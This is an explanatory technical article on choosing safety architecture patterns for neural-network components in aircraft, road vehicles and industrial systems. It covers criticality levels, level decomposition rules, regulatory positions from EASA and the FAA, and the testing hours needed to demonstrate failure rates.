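# Choosing an architectural pattern for machine learning in safety-critical autonomous systems

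## Safety architecture and the failures of learned components

A safety architecture is an arrangement of components meant to keep the failure of one from causing an accident. Engineers of aircraft, trains and industrial plant have developed many such arrangements over several decades, and they call the reusable ones architectural patterns. Many autonomous systems now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can yet show that a complex learned component meets the standard of correctness that regulators demand of critical software, so designers add other parts to catch or limit its errors.

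*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft braking system that uses a forward-facing camera to detect the No Entry signs marking restricted areas of an airport. A neural network classifies each image by whether it contains a sign. A further stage collects the results for 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive, and a braking controller then warns the crew or applies the brakes. Pai assumes a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a pilot who needs three seconds to react, and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. At 30 knots, the aircraft rolls about 46 metres before the pilot acts and another 20 before it stops. Detection has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, to find the sign.

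Several things can go wrong in that second. The network can miss the sign in too many images, leaving a distracted crew without a warning. It can report a sign on an empty taxiway and stop the aircraft unnecessarily. Obstacle detectors in cars and drones also draw a box around each object, and a misplaced box can lead the controller to steer around the wrong spot. A correct answer can come too late, or the computer can stop and deliver no answer. Safety analysts use lists of guidewords to find such failures. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) give one such list (omission, commission, early, late, value) and suspect that learned components will need additional words.

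The most important distinction for architecture is between loss of function, where no output arrives, and erroneous output, where a wrong output is presented as correct. A simple timer can detect a dead computer, but a missed sign is much harder to detect because the network's output is the same as its correct output for an empty taxiway. Fenn and colleagues observe that loss of function is easier to detect than erroneous output in conventional complex systems, and they expect the same of systems with machine learning. The consequences of a failure also depend on what other safeguards could prevent harm. In Pai's example, a lost alert and a false one are both rated as minor because the pilot is still looking out for the signs.

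### Faults, independence and the limits of the domain

Faults cause failures, and an architecture that protects against one kind of fault may not protect against another. A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown, such as a failed memory cell. Engineers cannot predict when one will occur, but they can estimate how often such faults happen. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

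Pai treats the errors of a trained network as systematic. Once training has ended the network is a fixed function, and an image that it misclassifies today it will misclassify tomorrow. The images themselves, however, arrive in an order that nobody controls, and so it still makes sense to speak of a probability of failure. Let Pr(x) be the probability of meeting input x in service, and let e(x) equal 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, summing over all possible inputs,

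Pr(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x).

The failure probability depends as much on the surroundings as on the network. If the same aircraft, running the same software, moves to an airport with more fog, Pr(x) changes and so does the failure probability.

Two redundant computers that run copies of one network protect against a broken chip, but both copies will misclassify the same image. This is a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail at once from one shared cause. A channel is a chain of components that can produce the output by itself. Channels are independent if they have no such shared causes, and designers have to establish this separately for each class of fault. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026), which presents a tool that selects safety patterns and processors together, shows that a checker can catch a design error in a function even when both run on the same processor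 core. The checker has to run on another core to catch a hardware fault in the function's core.

The usual remedy for systematic faults is diversity, which means building the redundant channels differently. Serban (2019), in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, argues that deep learning rules this out because only neural networks are accurate enough for tasks such as object recognition, and algorithms made from the same constructs share the same weaknesses. He relies on earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to deceive a network, and he did not test a redundant system. His conclusion that diverse redundancy is "impossible" goes further than that evidence, but his concern about shared weaknesses is reasonable.

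After a failure is detected, a fail-safe system moves to a state in which it can do no harm, often by stopping. A taxiing aircraft can do this, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its critical functions must be fail-operational, which means they continue after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. Serban gives car brakes as an intermediate case, since they cannot simply switch off but can degrade slowly while the driver finds a place to stop. A fail-silent component delivers no output after a fault, which turns a possible erroneous output into a loss of function. Aviation regulators use "fail-safe design" more broadly, for a group of eleven techniques that includes redundancy and warnings.

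The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a function should work. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the component. A new type of vehicle on a sunny freeway is inside the domain but may be out of distribution. A system can misjudge whether it is inside the domain or whether an input is out of distribution. A component that uses a camera to detect fog, for example, will sometimes be wrong. The National Academies add that networks tend to represent only the features their training task required. If a new object differs from known ones in some other way, a novelty detector built on those features will miss it.

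### Three scales of criticality

The proof that a function needs depends on the harm its failure could cause, and industries grade this on different scales.

In aviation, the development assurance level (DAL) of a function reflects how severe its failure would be, from E for no safety effect to A for catastrophic. A higher level requires a more rigorous development process. Each software or hardware item within the function also has its own level, the item DAL (IDAL).

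Industry and rail use the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The general standard IEC 61508 requires stricter software techniques at higher levels.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions that need only ordinary quality management are labeled QM.

These scales are not interchangeable. A is the most demanding DAL but the least demanding ASIL. Fenn and colleagues also regard SILs and DALs as different in kind, because the earlier work on patterns and SILs dealt mainly with reliability targets, whereas a DAL sets how rigorous a process must be. Evidence that a pattern suits SIL 3 therefore does not show that it suits any particular DAL.

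### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Conventional assurance of critical software starts from written requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test until they have exercised both. As Pai explains, the aviation guidelines deliberately leave failure probabilities out of this process. The aim is to find and correct mistakes, and confidence in the software comes from how rigorously engineers have searched for them.

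This method is hard to apply to a perception network because nobody knows how to write down, line by line, which patterns of pixels are a car. Developers supply training examples instead of a functional specification, and the National Academies point out that these examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. The network can also learn accidental patterns in the data, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

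Inspecting the code does not help much either. Serban notes that deep learning systems rely heavily on general computational libraries and contain very little code of their own. The difference between a good detector and a bad one lies in the weights learned in training. Processing a single image typically runs nearly every line of the program, so a tester can reach full code coverage almost immediately without learning how the detector will handle the next image.

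Some methods can mathematically prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the National Academies judge that these methods cover too narrow a range of changes and cannot scale to large networks. Developers of large vision networks therefore have to rely on testing.

Testing could in principle estimate the sum given above if the test images represented what the system will meet. But according to the National Academies, the validity of a learned component, and especially of its detectors for novelty and for the edge of the domain, depends on assumptions about the data that nobody can check before deployment. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rate of a learned component. They mention that the European aviation regulator's AI task force and the company Daedalean claimed in 2020 to have determined such a rate, but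 withheld the details of the method from the public. Pai has since started from the safety target and worked down to the network. In his example, the target is at most one failure in a thousand flight hours, and the fault analysis allows the learned component to miss signs in at most 2 of 10,000 flights. From this he derives how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. He calls the method initial, and his example concerns a failure of only minor severity.

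Designers can respond to the failures of learned components in two ways. They can improve the components, and a National Academies committee calls for redesigning them to keep a verified accuracy throughout their domain. They can also accept that the components will err and design the system to account for it. This would still be necessary with better components, because the same committee expects that learned perception "will never be perfect".

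### Where the catalogue comes from

The architectural patterns predate the problem of failures in learned components. According to Fenn and colleagues, the first edition of ARP4754, SAE International's recommended practice for aircraft development, listed five of them in 1996: partitioned design, dissimilar and independent designs, dissimilar designs that need not be independent, a main function in parallel with a monitor, and a main function in parallel with a backup.

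Software engineers assembled their own collections of patterns for embedded systems, the computers built into machines. Bruce Powel Douglass described monitored and redundant designs in books on real-time software, and Ashraf Armoush wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2010. Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013), in *Building a safety architecture pattern system*, revised the existing patterns and added to each a diagram of the safety argument it supports. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) describes a machine-readable version, which records whether a pattern lets a system fail safe, silent or operational and whether it suits the two higher or the two lower ASILs. Engineers developed these collections for conventional components, whose faults they could hope to find and correct. In 2019, Serban called for a comparable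 system of patterns for deep learning but said he had none to present yet.

In 2023, Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and Wilkinson studied how aviation designers can combine untrusted elements with trusted ones so that the whole system is acceptably safe. Some of them sat on the committee drafting AS6983, a process standard for aircraft products that use AI. When presenting the work in York, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues explained that a standard's format leaves no room for instructional material about architecture. The paper was a first step towards providing that material.

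They began with the single channel, where the learned component works alone, and then considered the monitor and backup patterns from the 1996 list, separately and in combination. They also added four patterns from more recent literature: run-time assurance, value overriding, function modification, and input partitioning and selection. They relied on argument rather than experiments, asking what someone would have to demonstrate for each pattern to satisfy aviation's assurance rules with a neural network inside. They concluded that the established patterns remain valid in principle but need modification to handle the ways learned components fail. They left voting schemes and several other known patterns for later analysis.

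Fenn and colleagues end the paper by recommending a catalogue of patterns, and possibly of their combinations, for systems that contain untrusted technology. They also recommend template assurance arguments to go with the catalogue, and a framework for judging whether a proposed pattern is credible in a given system, including how strictly each part should be assured.

*Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) collected 70 patterns from academic and practitioner literature in an online repository. Only nine concern security or safety, and the entry template has no field for criticality. SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that began in October 2022, aimed to devise safety patterns of increasing complexity for different levels of deep-learning use, according to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

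Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki give the most exact catalogue. For each of nine patterns, they record the range of SILs, the class of faults covered, the parts that must run on separate hardware, and the behaviour after a failure. They did not write it for learned components, and their fault model leaves out an important class of errors in such components. The model includes only systematic faults that differ between processor types or between algorithms, so it excludes a design fault that reappears in every implementation of the software. The errors of a network copied onto two kinds of processor are faults of this excluded kind. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki also warn that the SIL range is a necessary but not sufficient condition, since the tool computes no failure rates.

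None of these works is the graded catalogue for learned components that Fenn and colleagues had in mind. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists curating and verifying reusable patterns, with proof obligations and assurance claims, as a direction for research.

### The patterns and the failures they address

- Single channel: the learned component produces the output alone. It addresses no failure and serves as the baseline.
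- Active-monitor parallel design: a monitor checks the component and can reject its output. It addresses erroneous output.
- Backup parallel design: a second function takes over when the main one stops or reports itself faulty. It addresses loss of function.
- Monitor combined with backup: a monitor decides when the backup takes over. It addresses erroneous output where the function also has to continue.
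- Run-time assurance: assured monitors watch a less trusted function and switch to an assured fallback before the system becomes unsafe. It addresses unsafe behaviour of the less trusted function.
- Value overriding: a safe value replaces an estimate whose uncertainty is too high. It addresses erroneous values that the component itself marks as doubtful.
- Function modification: a further step corrects the output, for example by enlarging the box around an obstacle. It addresses inaccurate output, such as a misplaced object.
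- Partitioned design: barriers separate functions that share a computer. It addresses the spread of a failure from one function to another.
- Input partitioning and selection: different channels handle different regions of the input. It addresses errors in regions where the learned component performs poorly.
- Two-channel comparison: an output passes only if two channels agree. It addresses erroneous output from one channel.
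- Majority voting: three or more channels compute the output and the majority prevails. It addresses the failure of a minority of channels.
- Dissimilar designs: separate channels perform the same function by different means. It addresses common-cause failure.

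## Setting the criticality level and what it allows a learned component to carry

The evidence a learned component needs depends on the function it serves, so engineers determine how critical that function is before they choose a pattern. In aviation, they begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each aircraft function failed, before deciding how to implement that function.

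The analyst first lists the failure conditions. For Pai's airport braking system, these include a missing alert, a late alert, and a false alert that stops the aircraft. The analyst then grades each condition by its effect on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. The function is assigned the DAL that matches its most severe condition. Designers then divide the function among components and give each component its own level.

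| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | DAL | Target probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | B | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | C | below 10⁻⁵ |
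| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | D | below 10⁻³ |
| No safety effect | None | E | none |

These values apply to large transport aeroplanes, and regulators accept less strict targets for small ones. For large aeroplanes, regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable.

Analysts compare the probability target with the estimated rate of random hardware faults, while the DAL addresses systematic faults. Pai nevertheless applied a probability target to a learned component. His limit of one failure per thousand flight hours is the target for a minor failure condition.

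That minor rating depended on the pilot. If the same system, with the same network, taxied an aircraft with nobody on board, a missed sign might lead it onto an active runway, and the analyst would have to consider a much higher rating.

In industry, IEC 61508 bases the risk reduction required of a safety function on the danger posed by the machine or plant. One of its methods, the risk graph, combines four judgements: how bad the consequence would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the danger, and how likely the event would be without the safety function. The resulting safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level divides the rate by ten, so SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that acts only rarely, such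 as an emergency shutdown, analysts use the probability that it fails when needed, from at most one in ten at SIL 1 to at most one in ten thousand at SIL 4.

For road vehicles, analysts following ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event on severity of injury (S1 to S3), exposure to the driving situation (E1 to E4) and controllability by the people involved (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table of results. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A steering failure on a fast road reaches ASIL D because it could kill (S3), could happen on almost any trip (E4) and leaves the driver almost no way to respond (C3). If most drivers could cope with the failure, the controllability rating would drop to C2 and the level to ASIL C. A driverless car gets no such reduction, just as the aircraft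 without a pilot loses its minor rating.

### Dividing a level among components

Designers can give some components a lower criticality level than the function they support if other components protect against their errors. Each industry has its own rule for this assurance credit, but under every rule the credit depends on the components being independent of each other.

The aviation rule comes from ARP4754A, the 2010 revision of SAE's recommended practice, which ARP4754B replaced in 2023. Analysts look for functional failure sets, which are groups of members (functions or items) whose errors together would produce the failure condition. A member whose error alone would produce the condition takes the full level. If a catastrophic condition requires errors in several independent members, designers can develop either one member at A or two at B, with the others no lower than C. For a hazardous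 condition, they can develop either one member at B or two at C, with the others no lower than D.

Each additional member must meet the lower limit and also have the level that an error in it alone would warrant, considering all the failure conditions to which it contributes. A learned component that could cause a hazardous condition on its own needs level B, even when a level A monitor protects against a worse condition.

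ARP4754A distinguishes functional independence, where the functions differ enough to make a shared mistake in their requirements unlikely, from item development independence, where the items differ enough to make a shared mistake in their development unlikely. Two copies of one network have neither kind of independence. A network and a monitor trained on the same images are harder to classify, because a gap in the images affects both even if their software is completely different.

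Designers can take credit for splitting a function only once. They cannot split a level A function into two members at B, then treat one of those members as a new level B function and split it into two members at C. However finely they divide the design, every group of members whose joint errors would be catastrophic must contain one at A or two at B. Protection that has already lowered a failure's severity rating should not be counted again either. If the analyst rated a failure as minor because the pilot is looking out, the pilot should not also count as an independent member that lowers the level of a component.

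The automotive equivalent is ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two requirements, rated C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Each must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, and the elements that implement them must be sufficiently independent. Engineers demonstrate independence by analysing dependent failures, which include failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one element to another. Running the same software twice does not provide sufficient independence. If one element provides the ordinary function and the other is its safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should get the higher level.

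ISO 26262 is less strict than ARP4754A about dividing a requirement more than once. An element at level C that came from a level D requirement may be divided again into B and A. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because some activities, including integrating the elements, must still meet level D. The limits on random hardware failures for the whole function also do not change.

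IEC 61508 grades elements from 1 to 4 on systematic capability, which is the confidence that an element is free from systematic faults. If the function fails only when two sufficiently independent elements of the same grade both have a fault, designers may rate the pair one grade higher than either element. Two elements of grade 2 can therefore support a SIL 3 function. The standard allows this step only once, so designers cannot reach SIL 4 by combining pairs of pairs.

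These rules differ sharply in how low a learned component's assurance can be. In a car, it could be developed to QM within an ASIL D function if the other element is at ASIL D and is sufficient by itself. In an aircraft, it could go no lower than level C within a level A function. Under IEC 61508, a learned component with no demonstrated systematic capability gets no credit in the combination, so the conventional element has to meet the full SIL by itself. The software part of IEC 61508 also advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, but that entry does not cover other uses.

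### Current limits in aviation

An allocation rule determines which criticality level a component needs, but a regulator may not accept a learned component at that level. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its position in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance that anticipates future rules. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's classification) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2), and leaves more autonomous systems (Level 3) for later.

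For supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only applications whose "AI/ML constituents do not include IDAL A or B" items. The limit for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is IDAL D. EASA set the supervised limit because there is still little operational experience with the guidance and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not yet exist. EASA also says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents", and it intends to revisit this restriction as experience grows.

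EASA defines a constituent as a bounded collection of hardware or software items that supports one function of a subsystem. At least one item contains a learned model, and the collection also includes the conventional items that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. The exclusion of IDAL A and B therefore covers every item in the constituent, learned or not. On the literal wording, EASA would not accept a constituent with a conventional level A monitor inside its boundary, although the same monitor outside the boundary would be a traditional item under existing guidance.

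EASA is still preparing the rules that will eventually replace this guidance. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 2 the basis of the rulemaking. The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 is to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the first proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and as preventing safety-related systems from learning in service. That description does not name the permitted level.

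EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online essay about the draft's opening chapters, describes a new provision under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. An EASA board would judge each case, the level could not fall below a set minimum, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If the essay is accurate and the provision survives consultation, EASA would be relaxing its refusal to allow reductions, but only on the basis of a system's overall safety benefit. The essay describes no credit for a monitor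 or a fallback.

Industry has been writing a standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could recognise. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025, describes Draft 7 of the standard. The draft covers models trained by supervised learning before deployment and left unchanged in service. The hazard assessment still comes first, and developers cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns a level higher than IDAL C. For air traffic software, the draft goes one step further than EASA's guidance by admitting level 2 of one assurance scale and level 3 of another.

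The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. It had about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot to work through and planned a second ballot for March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents on its use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The FAA works more case by case than EASA. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, compare the two approaches from the applicant's side in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA resolves new questions through issue papers, which record how a particular project will show compliance. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with narrow functions of low criticality, such as advice to pilots at DAL D, and with models that do not change after deployment. Collins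 Aerospace obtained an approved issue paper for a neural network that recommends cruising levels, a DAL D function. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance the network needed.

The roadmap does not prescribe detailed certification rules, so it gives applicants no general limit on criticality. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects to the draft standard's emphasis on development processes and wants more evaluation of the trained model itself. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The committee writing the standard, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for IDAL A or B.

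### A level C component inside a level A function

Suppose a learned component steers an aircraft, and a wrong steering command would be catastrophic if it reached the controls. If designers add a conventional monitor and a conventional fallback, both developed to level A, can the learned component be at level C?

ARP4754A allows the learned component to be assigned a level as low as C because each functional failure set that includes it also has a member at level A. A wrong command reaches the controls only if the learned component errs and the monitor fails to reject the command. The aircraft loses its steering only if the learned component stops or is rejected and the fallback also fails. To qualify for level C, the learned component must be independent of the monitor and fallback, and its errors must have no worse than a major effect while both are working.

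ARP4754A's other arrangement, with two members at B, would put the learned component at B, which is higher than either EASA or the draft standard allows. The learned component would have to be at exactly C, because that is the lowest level ARP4754A permits for a member of a catastrophic failure set and the highest level EASA accepts for a supervised component.

The allocation also leaves the target for the whole function unchanged. Suppose the learned component issues a dangerous command once in a thousand flight hours. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the monitor may miss at most one in a million of those commands, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Developing the monitor to level A gives confidence that its software performs the specified check correctly, but does not show that the check catches enough dangerous commands. The miss rate must also be estimated from situations in which the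 learned component fails, because the monitor may be weakest there too.

EASA's position is harder to establish because its refusal of any "assurance level reduction" can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, EASA refuses to let a component move from level A to level C on the grounds that a monitor protects against it. The component would then need level A, which EASA does not accept either.

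The narrow reading depends on the order in which levels are assigned. Under ARP4754A, designers assign levels first to functions and then to the items that implement them. They might assign level C to the function performed by the learned component and then develop every item in its constituent to level C, so that no item has a lower level than its function. EASA's wording would then only prevent designers from lowering the items' levels further, for example by placing two networks in one constituent and claiming that each protects against the other.

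The wording favours the broad reading, since it makes no exception for reductions that designers decide outside the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues also lean towards this reading. They understand EASA to require the full rigour of the component's assigned level and to forbid assuming a lower criticality for it within a more critical system, though their phrase "assigned level" leaves open how the level was assigned.

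The draft standard has a similar ambiguity. SAE International and EUROCAE state the limit as an IDAL, which belongs to an item and is known only after allocation, so a level C item in a level A function would be within scope. But they also describe the limit as an outcome of the hazard assessment, which grades the failures of whole functions. Under that description, a catastrophic failure condition would exclude the design regardless of the learned item's level.

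ARP4754A therefore permits the arrangement, but nothing published shows that EASA or the FAA has accepted it. A designer should get the regulator's written agreement before committing to the architecture. EASA already handles early applications through project-specific documents called certification review items, and the FAA's issue papers serve a similar purpose. A designer who cannot accept that uncertainty should keep the learned component in functions at level C or below, where no reduction in level is needed.

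### AI guidance for industry and road vehicles

Guidance outside aviation relies less on a fixed ceiling and more on AI's role in the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies this role by usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make automated decisions for its function |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, as in diagnostics |
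| B1 | Serves only during development, for a function in which automated decisions using AI are possible |
| B2 | Serves only during development, for a function in which such decisions are not possible |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can still identify desirable properties and methods for achieving them. For Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of properties and methods. A small model whose behaviour engineers can analyse completely might be Class I. A large vision network is Class II at best, because it is hard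 to specify and test.

An architectural pattern can change a component's usage level without changing its class. Suppose a learned controller runs a machine and an independent conventional system can shut the machine down. If the shutdown system carries the whole safety function, the controller is not at level A1. But if the controller's mistakes make shutdowns more frequent, it is at level C rather than D. Its behaviour still matters to the safety case because a shutdown system designed for one demand a year may be inadequate for one demand a day.

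TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in early 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctions, and on ISO 21448, which covers harm from a function that works as designed but performs inadequately. A missed pedestrian may fall under ISO 21448 even when the network and its computer are running as intended. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on selecting architectural and development measures, and treats measures such as redundancy and monitoring as ways to reduce the effect of AI errors. ASIL decomposition still follows the rules in ISO 26262.

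Decomposition into D and QM puts nearly all the burden on the conventional element, which has to satisfy the safety requirement by itself. This looks attractive for a learned component, and it is feasible when the requirement is to keep a speed or a steering angle within fixed limits, which a conventional program can check. It is much harder when the requirement is to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. If Serban is right that only neural networks are accurate enough for such tasks, no conventional element could take the D side. Designers would then need another sensor that can detect the pedestrian by simpler means, or a requirement that does not depend on recognising one.

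## Using a learned component alone

In a single-channel design, the learned component produces the function's output, and nothing checks or replaces that output. Fenn and colleagues point out that the component must therefore meet all the function's safety requirements. If analysts rate a failure of the function as major, the network needs level C. If they also apply the probability target to the network, as Pai does, it may make no more than one error per 100,000 flight hours. The requirements cover both loss of function and erroneous output, because either affects the aircraft directly.

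A single channel can contain several components in series, each depending on the previous one's output, as in Pai's chain from camera to braking controller. In end-to-end learned control, one network replaces most of such a chain, turning camera images into steering commands, as in the driving system that Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016. Fenn and colleagues treat end-to-end control as a single-channel design. The network must meet the requirements for both recognition and control, and it need not produce any intermediate result, such as a list of obstacles, that engineers could compare with a known answer.

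Fenn and colleagues judge that the risk of using a single channel may be acceptable when the safety requirements are minimal, perhaps because the system has a limited scope of use, but probably not when they are moderate or higher. The amount of testing needed at each level supports this judgement, although they did not measure a limit.

### How much testing a failure rate requires

Suppose a component fails at an average rate of r per hour, and a failure in one hour does not affect the chance of failure in the next. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is

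P(no failures) = e^(−rT).

To claim with 95% confidence that a component fails less than r times per hour, engineers must test it for about 3/r hours without a failure. A component with a failure rate of r or higher has at most an e^(−rT) chance of running for T hours without failing, and e^(−rT) falls to 0.05 when rT = ln 20, which is about 3.

| Severity of the failure condition | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running without a break |
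|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required time to about 4.7/r hours, and two raise it to about 6.3/r. The component also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A component whose true failure rate equals the target has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/r hours without failure, compared with 74% for one whose rate is ten times lower.

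The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but its developers use tracing and code review as well as testing. Tracing and code review contribute little for a neural network, so testing has to support more of the safety case, although an assurance argument can also include other kinds of evidence.

### Assumptions behind the figures

The formula treats every hour of testing as an independent sample of operating conditions. Ten aircraft that each taxi for an hour at one airport in the same fog capture very similar images, so their ten hours may provide little more evidence than one.

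The test hours must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose snow at night accounts for one hour in 10,000 of an aircraft's operation. A representative test of 300,000 hours would include only 30 such hours. Thirty hours without failure show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about one in ten hours. That bound is enough to meet the overall target of 10⁻⁵ because the conditions are rare. But if the operator moves the aircraft to a northern airport where one hour in 100 is snowy and dark, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 hours.

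The formula also assumes that the software does not change. Retraining a network changes its weights and so produces a new function, which may fix the errors that engineers noticed but introduce others. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours then restarts at zero.

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running recorded inputs through the new model. This works best when the component's output does not affect its later inputs. A new steering network, for example, would take the vehicle along a slightly different path, so the old recordings would no longer represent its inputs. The recordings also stop being an independent test once developers have used them to train or adjust the new model.

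The FAA's initial preference for fixed models avoids this problem. In Europe, even changing the computer that runs a fixed model requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation said during a panel at a business aviation convention that he could imagine periodic updates that improve safety without full recertification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). He added that regulators and industry still have to define how this would work.

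### What a large fleet can contribute

Three billion hours is more attainable with a large fleet. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would reach 300,000 hours in less than a day and three billion in ten years. Aviation fleets are much smaller. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about five weeks to reach 300,000 hours and a thousand years to reach three billion.

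A fleet of cars can provide useful evidence about quite low failure rates. But if the network already controls the cars, the public bears the risk while developers collect that evidence. Developers can reduce the risk by running the network in shadow mode, in which it processes live inputs while a person or an older system keeps control. Shadow mode suits a detector better than a steering network, because developers can't see where the steering network's commands would have taken the car.

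Someone also has to notice the failures. If a detector misses a pedestrian who was never in the car's path, the car continues normally and may record nothing unusual. If the operator discovers only one failure in ten, then 3/r hours without a known failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10r.

Frequent updates also limit what fleet data can demonstrate. If the operator of the million cars replaces the model every month, each version accumulates about 25 million hours. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of only about one failure per eight million hours, so the fleet could run for decades without demonstrating one per billion hours for any version.

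The same arithmetic applies to events instead of hours. Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel that developers at Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train algorithms that detect other aircraft. Even if they had reserved that many independent encounters for testing and seen no misses, they could have claimed only that the miss rate was below about one in 5,700.

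### The Collins cruise-level function

Collins Aerospace chose a much easier case for its first agreement with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Because the function only gives advice, it is at DAL D.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted a description of the network's design, intended use and intended operating conditions. It also described how it had collected and selected the training data, and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings. It provided test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the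 agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

The issue paper approves a method of showing compliance. Equipment containing the function still needs its own approval, and the issue paper is not evidence that the network is in service on aircraft.

Evans reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told the panel the purpose was to test the certification path rather than offer a new capability. The work with the FAA took more than a year. Ford also stressed that Collins trains its models before installation and then freezes them.

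Unlike with most learned components, developers could also check this function against a conventional algorithm, which can calculate the recommended altitude for any input. They could run millions of comparisons without flying an aircraft. A network that finds signs in camera images has no such reference, so people usually have to label real images. The Collins agreement is therefore good evidence that the FAA can accept a network at DAL D, but weaker evidence that it would accept a vision network at that level.

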